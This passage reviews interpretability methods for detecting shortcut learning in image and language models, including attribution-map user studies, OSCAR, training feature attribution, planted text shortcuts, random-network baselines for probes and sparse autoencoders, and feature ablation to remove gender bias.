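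The explanations were still of some use to the uninformed group. Their median rating of faulty models was 3 with any of the explanations and 4 with predictions alone, and the paper marks these results as statistically significant. People who saw influential training images were just as cautious about normal models, so their caution did not help them tell the two apart. Those who saw SmoothGrad maps or TCAV scores still gave normal models a 4.

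A one-point difference in medians is a coarse measure, and, oddly, informed participants who saw only predictions rated faulty models above normal ones. The study is reasonable evidence that maps don't make an unknown fault obvious to a mixed group of users, but weaker evidence about an experienced auditor with time to examine hundreds of maps.

Instructions can also determine what a user study measures. In the study in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), participants look for irrelevant concepts that image classifiers use. They first get an explanation of shortcuts, with the example of a model that recognises wolves by the snow behind them. This makes sense if the aim is to repair the models, but the study cannot measure what participants would have noticed without the explanation.

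### Information that people may not see

A map could contain evidence of a fault that people fail to recognise. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (Cardozo, Islas Montero et al., 2022) tested this by replacing the human reader with a trained classifier.

The first criticism was of the similarity measures. In a test with artificial maps, an ideal map scored 1.000 on the known-signal measure, but pure noise scored 0.965, so a high score means little without a baseline. Scores for maps also cannot be compared with scores for concepts or training images, because the units differ.

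Their alternative has these steps:

1. Train 100 models that depend on an artefact and 100 that do not, each from different starting weights.
2. Make attribution maps with 70 models from each group.
3. Train a classifier to tell from a single map which group its model belongs to.
4. Measure the classifier's accuracy on maps from the remaining 30 models in each group.

This accuracy is the Explainer Divergence Score. If the maps contain no information about the fault, it should be about 50%. The idea comes from information theory. With equal numbers of maps from both groups, the lowest average loss that any classifier can reach, in bits, is

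$$\text{lowest loss} = 1 - D_{\mathrm{JS}}$$

where $D_{\mathrm{JS}}$, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 if the two groups produce the same distribution of maps and 1 if their maps never overlap. The team reports accuracy because real classifiers were rarely good enough for their loss to estimate the divergence well.

The experiments used two collections of computer-generated images: dSprites, which contains flat shapes, and 3dshapes, which contains solid objects in a simple room. The models had to name the shape. The artefact was a small square in the corner, a vertical stripe, or noise over the whole image. The table gives the classifier's accuracy on maps from integrated gradients. The "hardest images" don't contain the artefact and belong to classes that had no link with it.

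| Artefact | dSprites, all images | dSprites, hardest images | 3dshapes, all images | 3dshapes, hardest images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 79.9% | 59.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Stripe | 83.1% | 68.9% | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| Noise | 71.7% | 61.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |

A single map identified the faulty models with 72% to 83% accuracy on dSprites and almost perfectly on 3dshapes. Lists of influential training images did better than maps on dSprites (80% to 89%) but worse on 3dshapes (68% to 87%). Concept scores did worst on nearly every test.

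Most surprisingly, the classifier was nearly always right on the hardest 3dshapes images, even though the team thought the maps for those images contained nothing a person could use. Cardozo and colleagues conclude that explanations often contain information about a fault that people can't perceive. They did not test any people, but their conclusion fits the ratings from the 200-person study.

This does not give an auditor a way to find an unknown artefact. The classifier needs many models labelled as faulty or sound, and the team trained it separately for each artefact. A classifier that recognises models affected by a stripe might not recognise models affected by a tag. It could also be using some other consistent difference between faulty and sound models. For example, training on noisy images might change a network's gradients everywhere, which would help explain why the classifier succeeded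 on images unrelated to the artefact.

### Comparing ranked regions across three models

*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) introduced OSCAR, a statistical method that looks in a single model for shortcuts linked to an attribute such as a patient's sex. Networks can often tell a patient's sex from a chest X-ray or brain scan even where doctors can't see how, so a person reading attribution maps would not know what to look for.

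OSCAR works as follows:

1. Train a reference model for the same task on data in which the attribute is about equally common in each class. Train an attribute model on the same images to predict the attribute itself.
2. Make attribution maps of the same test images with the audited model and the two new ones.
3. Divide each map into regions, average the attribution in each region, and rank the regions by importance.
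4. Take each region's median rank over all test images, which gives one ranking per model.
5. Calculate the correlation between the audited model's ranking and the attribute model's, controlling for the reference model's.
6. Reassign the ranks to regions at random 10,000 times, and count how often this produces a correlation at least as strong.

Step 5 uses the partial correlation from the overlapping-video study. Suppose the task is to recognise blond hair, the attribute is gender, and there are only four regions, with rank 1 as the most important:

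| Region | Audited model | Gender model | Reference model | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hair | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0.08 |
| Eyes | 3 | 2 | 2 | −0.28 |
| Jaw | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2.72 |
| Background | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1.08 |

The audited model's ranking has a correlation of 0.8 with the gender model's and 0.4 with the reference model's, and the last two have a correlation of 0.2. The partial correlation is

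$$\frac{0.8 - 0.4\times 0.2}{\sqrt{(1-0.4^2)(1-0.2^2)}} \approx 0.80$$

The last column of the table gives each region's contribution to this agreement. To calculate it, we take how far the audited and gender models' ranks each differ from the rank predicted from the reference model, and multiply the two differences. The jaw contributes most, because both models rank it higher than predicted. The background also contributes, but only because both models rank it lower than predicted, so a positive contribution does not always mean that the audited model uses the region.

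#### Results on faces, X-rays and brain scans

The team tested OSCAR on three tasks: recognising blond hair in photographs of faces, fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, and Alzheimer's disease in brain MRI scans. They made gender or sex a strong shortcut in each. In the face data, 99.5% of the 10,000 training images showed either blond women or non-blond men.

The partial correlation was 0.85 to 0.97 for faces, 0.76 to 0.92 for chest X-rays and 0.89 for brain scans. The team then added training images that broke the pattern until they made up 40% of the set. Accuracy rose for the group with the lowest accuracy, and the partial correlation fell below zero for faces and towards zero for most of the chest X-ray models. OSCAR's score therefore followed the strength of the shortcut in these tests.

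A simpler check did not distinguish the biased face model from the balanced one. A linear classifier could read gender from the biased model's internal features with an area under the ROC curve of 0.982, but it did almost as well on the balanced model (0.972), because a model can represent an attribute without relying on it.

The team also used the region maps to intervene at a late layer of the network, reducing the influence of regions linked to gender and increasing that of regions linked to the task. For one face model, the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of hair colour and gender rose from 20.8% to 74.8%. Shuffled maps gave 21.1% on average, so the location of the regions mattered. A second face model improved from 17.2% to 38.0%. For chest X-rays, one model gained about four points and the other lost one.

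The permutation test is less convincing than these interventions. Most of the maps came from GradCAM at the last convolutional layer, which in ResNet-50 has a grid of only 7 × 7 positions. OSCAR stretches this grid over the image and divides it into more regions than there were positions, so neighbouring regions tend to have similar ranks. Shuffling the regions destroys this smoothness, which makes chance correlations look rarer than they are, so the p-values are probably too small.

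#### What OSCAR needs to know

An analyst can use OSCAR without knowing where the shortcut is or what it looks like, but must suspect the attribute, have a label for it on each image, and have enough varied data to train the reference model. The images must also be roughly aligned, so that a given region shows the same thing in each.

An auditor could run OSCAR on every variable in a dataset's records, such as the scanner, the hospital and the patient's age. This would widen the search, but each variable needs two new models, and testing many variables produces some significant results by chance. The search would also miss any artefact that nobody recorded.

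EEG data meet the alignment requirement because electrodes sit at about the same places on every head. For the fist task, the attribute could be the direction of gaze, if the researchers had recorded it. The reference model would be the obstacle, for the same reason that a clean control model would be. OSCAR might also miss the slope of the spectrum, as a single attribution map would.

### Several shortcuts in one dataset

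OSCAR produces one ranking for a whole dataset, which could hide a shortcut that affects only some images. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026) therefore makes the three-model comparison separately for each image and produces two maps. The shortcut map shows where the audited model agrees with the attribute model after controlling for the reference model. The task map shows where the audited model agrees with the reference model after controlling for the attribute model.

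The team then looks for patterns that recur across images, which it calls shortcut groups. It uses non-negative matrix factorisation to describe each image's pair of maps as a mixture of a few such patterns, usually eight. Spectral Relevance Analysis also groups maps, but it uses only the audited model's attributions.

The groups can help an auditor decide which images to inspect first. The team calculates the error rate $\epsilon_k$ of each group $k$ on half of the test images. An image in the other half then gets the risk score

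$$\text{risk}(x) = \sum_k \pi_k(x)\,\epsilon_k$$

where $\pi_k(x)$ is the share of group $k$ in that image's mixture. If an image is 70% a pattern with a 40% error rate and 30% a pattern with a 10% error rate, its risk is 0.31.

The team tested two kinds of network on five datasets: the faces and chest X-rays from the earlier study, birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, tissue samples from several hospitals, and skin lesions from two sources. The riskiest 20% of images contained 32% to 74% of all errors, compared with 20% expected from random selection.

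This is useful for finding errors, but the shortcut maps contribute little. When the team built the groups from shortcut maps alone, the riskiest fifth contained only 20% to 31% of the errors. Ranking images without groups, by how poorly the audited model's map agreed with the reference model's, beat the full method in nine of ten combinations of dataset and network.

This may be because each map explains its own model's answer. When the audited model is wrong and the reference model is right, their maps are therefore likely to differ. Listing the images on which the two models give different answers might find many of the same errors without any maps.

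Masking tests the shortcut maps more directly. The team covered an eighth of each image, choosing the regions with the highest shortcut scores but excluding those that also had high task scores. If these regions contained the shortcut, covering them should have narrowed the accuracy gap between the best-served and worst-served groups. With group-level maps, the gap narrowed in only three of the ten combinations. Covering the task regions lowered accuracy in all ten, so the task maps were better at locating evidence that the models needed.

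Changing the network's internal features worked better. Weakening shortcut regions while strengthening task regions narrowed the gap in all ten combinations, by 0.1 to 12.8 percentage points. Weakening the shortcut regions alone gave mixed results, particularly for tissue samples and skin lesions. Achara and colleagues suggest that differences in staining, colour and resolution are spread across those images, which would make them hard to remove one region at a time.

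The method requires the same prior knowledge as OSCAR, including a label for the suspected attribute. It can still reveal that one attribute produces several visual patterns. The team proposes that auditors first use other software to find groups of images with many errors, then draw candidate attributes from those groups.

### Looking for the artefact in the training images

Training feature attribution is the only one of these methods that needs no label for the suspected artefact. It can also show an artefact that is missing from the test image, as when a network mistook a sheep for a cow because the image lacked a coloured patch.

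The method first measures how closely a training image and a test image are related in the network's learning. With $\theta$ as the network's weights and $\mathcal L$ as its loss on an image, the score is

$$S = \cos\big(\nabla_\theta \mathcal L(x_{\text{train}}),\ \nabla_\theta \mathcal L(x_{\text{test}})\big)$$

A positive score means that a small training step on the first image would also reduce the loss on the second. A negative score means that the step would increase it. An analyst who wants to explain an error proceeds as follows:

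1. Choose a misclassified test image and calculate $S$ for every training image.
2. Select the images with the most extreme scores, either helpful or harmful.
3. Calculate the gradient of $S$ with respect to each pixel of a selected image, which gives an attribution map of that training image.
4. Look for something that the highlighted areas have in common.

In one example, a network mistook a sheep for a dog. The two most harmful training images were one of a dalmatian and one of a dog with a sheep, and the map of the second highlighted the dog.

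*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* tests whether the highlighted pixels matter by using them for further training. The researchers took 1,000 pairs of images, kept only the top-scoring 20% of pixels in the first image of each pair, and trained the network for one step on the masked image. The loss on the second image fell by 0.078 on average. When they kept a random 20% of pixels instead, the loss rose by 0.083. The top-scoring pixels had a clear advantage until the researchers kept 70% of each image.

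A separate experiment measured how well the method locates a shortcut. The researchers trained networks to recognise dogs, ships and cars, varying the share of dog images that carried a coloured patch from 0% to 100%. They then added the patch to pictures of ships. As the patch became more common among the dogs, the networks mistook more of these ships for dogs. A larger share of the highest-scoring pixels in the most harmful training images also fell inside the patch.

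That trend is weaker evidence than it seems. When few dogs have the patch, the most harmful training images may not contain it, so their maps cannot highlight it. The share would then rise as patches became more common, even if the method were no better at detecting reliance. The patch is also conspicuous, so the researchers would need clean control models to rule out that the maps highlight it only because it stands out.

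The method requires access to the training data, a correct label for the test image, and an artefact that a person can recognise. It also requires a reason to examine a particular image. Errors are the natural place to start, but the sheep experiment would have produced few errors if the researchers had included the patch in the test images.

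## Do the checks carry over to language models?

Researchers developed most of these checks for photographs. A language model reads a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), so an attribution map of its input is a text with some words highlighted. A shortcut can be a single token, but also the order of two tokens, the grammar of a sentence or the length of the whole text. Many explanations of language models concern their activations (the numbers the network computes internally) rather than the words they read.

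To score even one token, the analyst has to choose how to reduce its gradient to a single number. The model turns each token into a vector of several hundred numbers, so the gradient for that token is a vector too. Suppose the vectors had only three numbers, and a token with the vector (1, 1, 0.5) had a gradient of (3, −4, 1). The gradient's length is 5.1, which makes the token look important, but its mean is 0. Gradient times input gives −0.5, which is weak evidence against the class.

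### Planted shortcuts in text

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, measured how much such choices matter by planting shortcuts in three collections of film reviews and online comments:

1. Invent tokens that do not occur in the data, and a rule by which they determine the label.
2. Add examples that contain these tokens and carry the label that the rule dictates, until the dataset is 20% larger.
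3. Train one model on the mixed data and another of the same design on the original data.
4. Test both on new examples whose labels follow the rule.
5. Make attribution maps with the model trained on the mixed data, and check whether the planted tokens get the highest scores.

Under the simplest rule, one token determined the label. Under another, that token counted only if a second special token was also present. Under the last, the same two tokens always appeared and their order determined the label.

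The fourth step confirmed that the maps had a known right answer. Models trained on the mixed data reached at least 99.7% accuracy, compared with 50% for those trained on the original data. The table shows, for long film reviews, the share of planted tokens that each method ranked at the top. BERT is a language model from 2018, and the LSTM is an older design that reads a text word by word.

| Method | LSTM: one token | LSTM: token in context | LSTM: ordered pair | BERT: one token | BERT: token in context | BERT: ordered pair |
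|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the gradient | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Integrated gradients, best baseline for BERT | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 |

For BERT, using the gradient's length gave nearly perfect results in all three collections, but using its mean gave scores of only 0.34 to 0.46. For the LSTM, every method in the table found single-token shortcuts in these reviews, but none did as well with token pairs. As with the image classifiers, a method that works for one network and one kind of shortcut can fail on a different network or shortcut.

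This is a strong positive control, but it measures only missed shortcuts. Every model whose maps the team scored relied on the planted tokens, so the results do not show how often a method would highlight those tokens in a model that did not rely on them. The tokens were also new to the vocabulary and might have received high attribution for that reason, although the team reduced this risk for the two-token rules by scattering one of the tokens through ordinary examples.

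Some later work treats high attribution as proof of a shortcut. *DBR* (2025), a method for training less biased models, treats the words with the highest integrated gradients scores as shortcuts. In a sentiment classifier, those words would often include "terrible" and "wonderful", which the model should use.

### Actor names in film reviews

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) include the missing comparison in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*. They trained GPT-2, a small generative language model, to classify film reviews as positive or negative, after adding one "good" actor's name to some of the positive training reviews and one "bad" actor's name to some of the negative ones. The names appeared in only 0.3% of the reviews, so a fault like this would hardly affect ordinary validation accuracy. Yet inserting the "bad" actor into positive reviews lowered accuracy from 84.1% to 54.3%, and inserting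 the "good" actor into negative reviews lowered it from 69.9% to 33.4%.

The team then compared the attributions of a shortcut name with those of a random name in the same reviews. LIME separated the two kinds of name better than integrated gradients did. So did a new method based on attention heads, the parts of the network that move information from one token to another. It scores token $i$ by

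$$\text{score}_i = \sum_h A_{h,i}\,\mathrm{LD}(x_i W_h)$$

where $A_{h,i}$ is the attention that head $h$ pays to the token, $x_i W_h$ is what the head would copy from it, and LD is how far that would push the output towards one label over the other. The sum covers only heads with a large effect on the label.

Switching off these heads gave a direct test of what they were doing:

| Review | Actor named | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
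|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Original | 82.5% | 82.2% |
| Positive | "Bad" | 62.9% | 81.4% |
| Negative | Original | 72.5% | 73.1% |
| Negative | "Good" | 31.6% | 61.8% |

The average loss from a misleading name fell from 30 points to 6, and accuracy with the original names barely changed. Most of the remaining loss came from the "good" actor in negative reviews. Eshuijs and colleagues tested only names, and they warn that their scores could mislead when a model gathers the meaning of a sentence at its final full stop, because the full stop would then look important even though the evidence came from the words before it.

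### Patterns that are not single words

Word maps are less suited to patterns that involve a whole text. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) reports that language models rely on links between a sentence's grammar and its subject area, which no single word carries. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), integrated gradients singled out the cue when it was a planted word. When the cue was the length of the text, they singled out no word, and the researchers turned to controlled interventions.

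Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, test for patterns by editing them out. A language model proposes patterns and writes each one as a line of code that is either true or false of any text. The program keeps those associated with a label in two separate parts of the data. It then checks whether the classifier gives that label too often when the pattern is present but the label is wrong, which is close to a test of reliance. Finally, a second language model rewrites texts to remove the pattern while preserving their meaning, and the program measures the change in the classifier's output:

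$$\Delta p = p(y \mid \text{edited text}) - p(y \mid \text{original text})$$

They applied this to the task of classifying whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Of ten patterns associated with a label, BERT used nine and RoBERTa, a related model, used six. Neither model used the pattern in which the first sentence contains "always" or "every" and the second contains "never" or "no", although the odds of a contradiction were ten times as high when it was present.

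For sentiment, BERT used none of the five testable patterns in one dataset and none of the eight in another. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this because sentiment words express what the task measures. BERT may still use such words, since an edit that removes "awful" but keeps the review negative will usually replace it with another negative word, so the output should hardly change.

The edits are imperfect interventions. People checked 100 of them and found that 94 preserved the correct label. But a rewrite can also change other things, and sometimes removes several patterns at once. The equivalent of a sham control would be a rewrite that changes as many words but leaves the pattern in place.

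The same program found patterns of length and format in RewardBench2, a collection of preferred and rejected answers for testing the models that score chatbot responses. Nine of the ten strongest patterns in one part of the collection did not involve particular words. The team did not test whether any scoring model used the patterns, so these results show only association.

On larger models, researchers often check attributions without planting a shortcut. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) uses models with up to 32 billion parameters, replaces the vectors of the highest-scoring tokens with zeros, and measures how far the probability of the correct next word falls. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) includes random maps for comparison, which score poorly on its measures, as they should. Such tests can establish that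 a model is sensitive to the highlighted words, but not whether it uses them as a shortcut or for a good reason. Zero vectors may also be as far from a language model's training inputs as blacked-out patches are from a brain-scan classifier's.

### Sentiment in a random network

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to predict some property of the input, such as its sentiment. If the probe predicts well, the activations contain information about that property.

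*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain whose activity appeared to predict the emotional situations. The analysis had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. In 10,000 tests of pure noise, about ten will pass a significance threshold of 0.001 by chance.

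Méloux and colleagues produced a similar result with a BERT model with entirely random weights. They fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and averaged each sentence's activations over its tokens. Several of the main patterns in the activations correlated with sentiment, and a probe predicted sentiment better than chance.

The comparison with the salmon is inexact because a random network can carry real information about its input. It gives each word its own random vector, so a probe can learn which vectors tend to occur in negative reviews. The probe's accuracy may be genuine, but it cannot come from BERT's training.

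Their remedy is to compare the trained network with many random ones. The analyst calculates a score $T$, such as the probe's accuracy, for the trained network, and scores $T_1$ to $T_B$ for $B$ networks with new random weights. The p-value is

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random networks with } T_b \ge T}{B + 1}$$

The team used 20 random networks and 1,000 sentences. Probes on every layer of the trained BERT clearly beat guessing, but none differed significantly from probes on the random networks. For parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only probes on the middle layers still differed significantly from those on the random networks, and the effects were much smaller than when the baseline was always giving the most common answer.

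With 20 random networks, the trained one must beat all of them for the result to be significant at the 0.05 level. The p-value is then 1/21, or 0.048, but it rises to 0.095 if a single random network does as well. If 3% of all random networks could match the trained one, at least one would appear among the 20 in 46% of experiments. The sentiment result is therefore weak evidence that BERT learned nothing relevant, especially since its advantage over the random networks grew in the later layers. It is much better evidence that beating chance is too easy a test for a probe.

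Even a probe that passes this test does not show that the model uses a shortcut, because a network can represent a property without relying on it, as the balanced face classifier did with gender. Probes can also miss the errors that a shortcut causes. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) describes language models that confidently give false answers based on misleading correlations, such as one between surnames and nationality, and finds that probes meant to detect false answers fail on these answers.

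### Autoencoders with random parts

A sparse autoencoder rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a list of many thousands. Researchers hope that each feature matches one recognisable concept, such as legal language.

To judge the features, researchers often have a language model describe when a feature is active, then test whether the description predicts the feature's activity on other texts. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this test to Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained autoencoders on each model and on versions of it with random weights. In many settings, features from the random models scored about as well as those from the trained ones, particularly for the larger models. As a control, the team gave each token a new random vector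 every time it appeared. Scores then fell to about chance, which shows that the test doesn't give high scores to all features.

The features themselves differed. In random models, they tended to respond to only one or a few tokens, in late layers as well as early ones. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as expected if they represented something more abstract. Heap and colleagues conclude that a feature can score well without reflecting learned computation, and they recommend routine comparisons with random models.

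In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised the autoencoder instead of the language model. Working with Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, they kept part of each autoencoder at or near its random starting values.

| Measure | Fully trained autoencoder | Partly random autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation reconstructed | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Score for descriptions of features | 0.90 | 0.87 |
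| Prediction of concepts from a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Targeted editing of the model's knowledge | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The partly random version that matched the fully trained autoencoders on descriptions could still learn a good deal. It kept each feature's direction at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random start, which allows a turn of up to about 37°. A direction that started at right angles to a meaningful one could therefore end with a similarity of 0.6 to it.

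Their experiment with artificial activations avoids this problem because the true features were known. Three of four autoencoder designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the 3,200 true features, although they reconstructed about 71% of the variation in the activations. These designs found the most common features and missed the rare ones. If real networks behave the same way, an autoencoder could easily miss a shortcut that affects only a few inputs.

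### Removing gender from a profession classifier

Features can still be useful for repairing a model. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained a linear classifier on Pythia-70M's activations to tell professors from nurses using short biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted the label perfectly.

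They removed the shortcut with these steps:

1. Use autoencoders to split Pythia's activations into features.
2. Estimate how much the classifier's output would change if each feature were zero. This is occlusion inside the network, and the team approximated it with integrated gradients.
3. Read texts that activate each influential feature, and decide whether it has anything to do with the profession.
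4. Set the irrelevant features to zero.
5. If necessary, retrain the classifier on the original biased data without them.

The team judged 55 of 67 influential features irrelevant, including one that responded to words associated with women. They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. "Gender" in the table is how often the classifier's answer matched the person's gender, which should be 50%.

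| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst of the four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| 55 features removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons removed, chosen with the balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The improvement appeared on data where gender no longer predicted the profession, which is good evidence that the chosen features carried the shortcut. Removing the neurons that contributed most to gender predictions helped much less. Unlike a clean control model, the repair also needed no balanced training data.

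This repair is weaker evidence that people can find a shortcut they don't suspect. The method doesn't require people to name the shortcut beforehand, but Marks and colleagues had built gender into the data and judged the features themselves. Gendered words are also easy to recognise, and Pythia-70M is a very small model. Repeating the repair with a partly random autoencoder would show how much it depends on the learned features.

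*SAEBench* (2025) turned the procedure into an automatic score for autoencoders:

$$S = \frac{A_{\text{abl}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{base}}}$$

The three accuracies are those of the repaired classifier, the biased one and one trained on unbiased data. The profession figures above would give a score of (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9) = 0.86. However, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) reports that the score also depends on settings of the classifier trained inside the benchmark, so a difference in score between two autoencoders may come from those settings rather than from the autoencoders.

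Later work removes the unwanted concept while a language model is learning a new task. kh4dien, Casademunt and colleagues (2025) report in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* that this can reduce sensitivity to a misleading cue even when every training example contains it. In Casademunt, Juang and colleagues (2025), *Steering Fine-Tuning Generalization with Targeted Concept Ablation*, the method worked in only 10 of 16 scenarios built from pairs of multiple-choice questions. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) aims to find the unwanted direction without labels, so nobody has to pick it out by hand.

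### Which checks need changing

Planted shortcuts and balanced test sets carry over to text almost unchanged, and they can be easier to build in text than in EEG. A researcher can change only the actor's name in a film review, but can't easily replace a leftward glance with a rightward one in an EEG recording. Length and grammar are harder to vary on their own, because changing either usually changes the words as well.

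Weight randomisation began as a check on saliency maps for image models, and it needs a new null model when the explanation concerns activations. The activations of a language model with random weights still carry information about the input words, so a probe or an autoencoder can find structure in them. Either method therefore has to do better on the trained model than on a range of random models, and an autoencoder should also outperform partly randomised versions of itself.

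Neither comparison identifies a shortcut. In the profession experiment, the biased classifier and the one trained on balanced data both read the same unchanged activations of Pythia-70M. A probe for gender would therefore give the same result for both, although only the biased one relied heavily on gender. The comparison has to include the classifier's decisions, as the accuracy test on balanced data did.

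The evidence is thinnest for large models that write free text. The planted-shortcut tests of attribution methods used an LSTM, BERT and GPT-2, each with only two possible answers. A chatbot's shortcut might affect its tone or its willingness to agree, so an analyst would first have to decide which output to attribute. Training a large model from scratch on clean data is also rarely practical. It would take less compute to fine-tune two copies of the same large model, one on data where a cue predicts the preferred answer and the other on balanced data as the clean control, and then compare their attribution maps.
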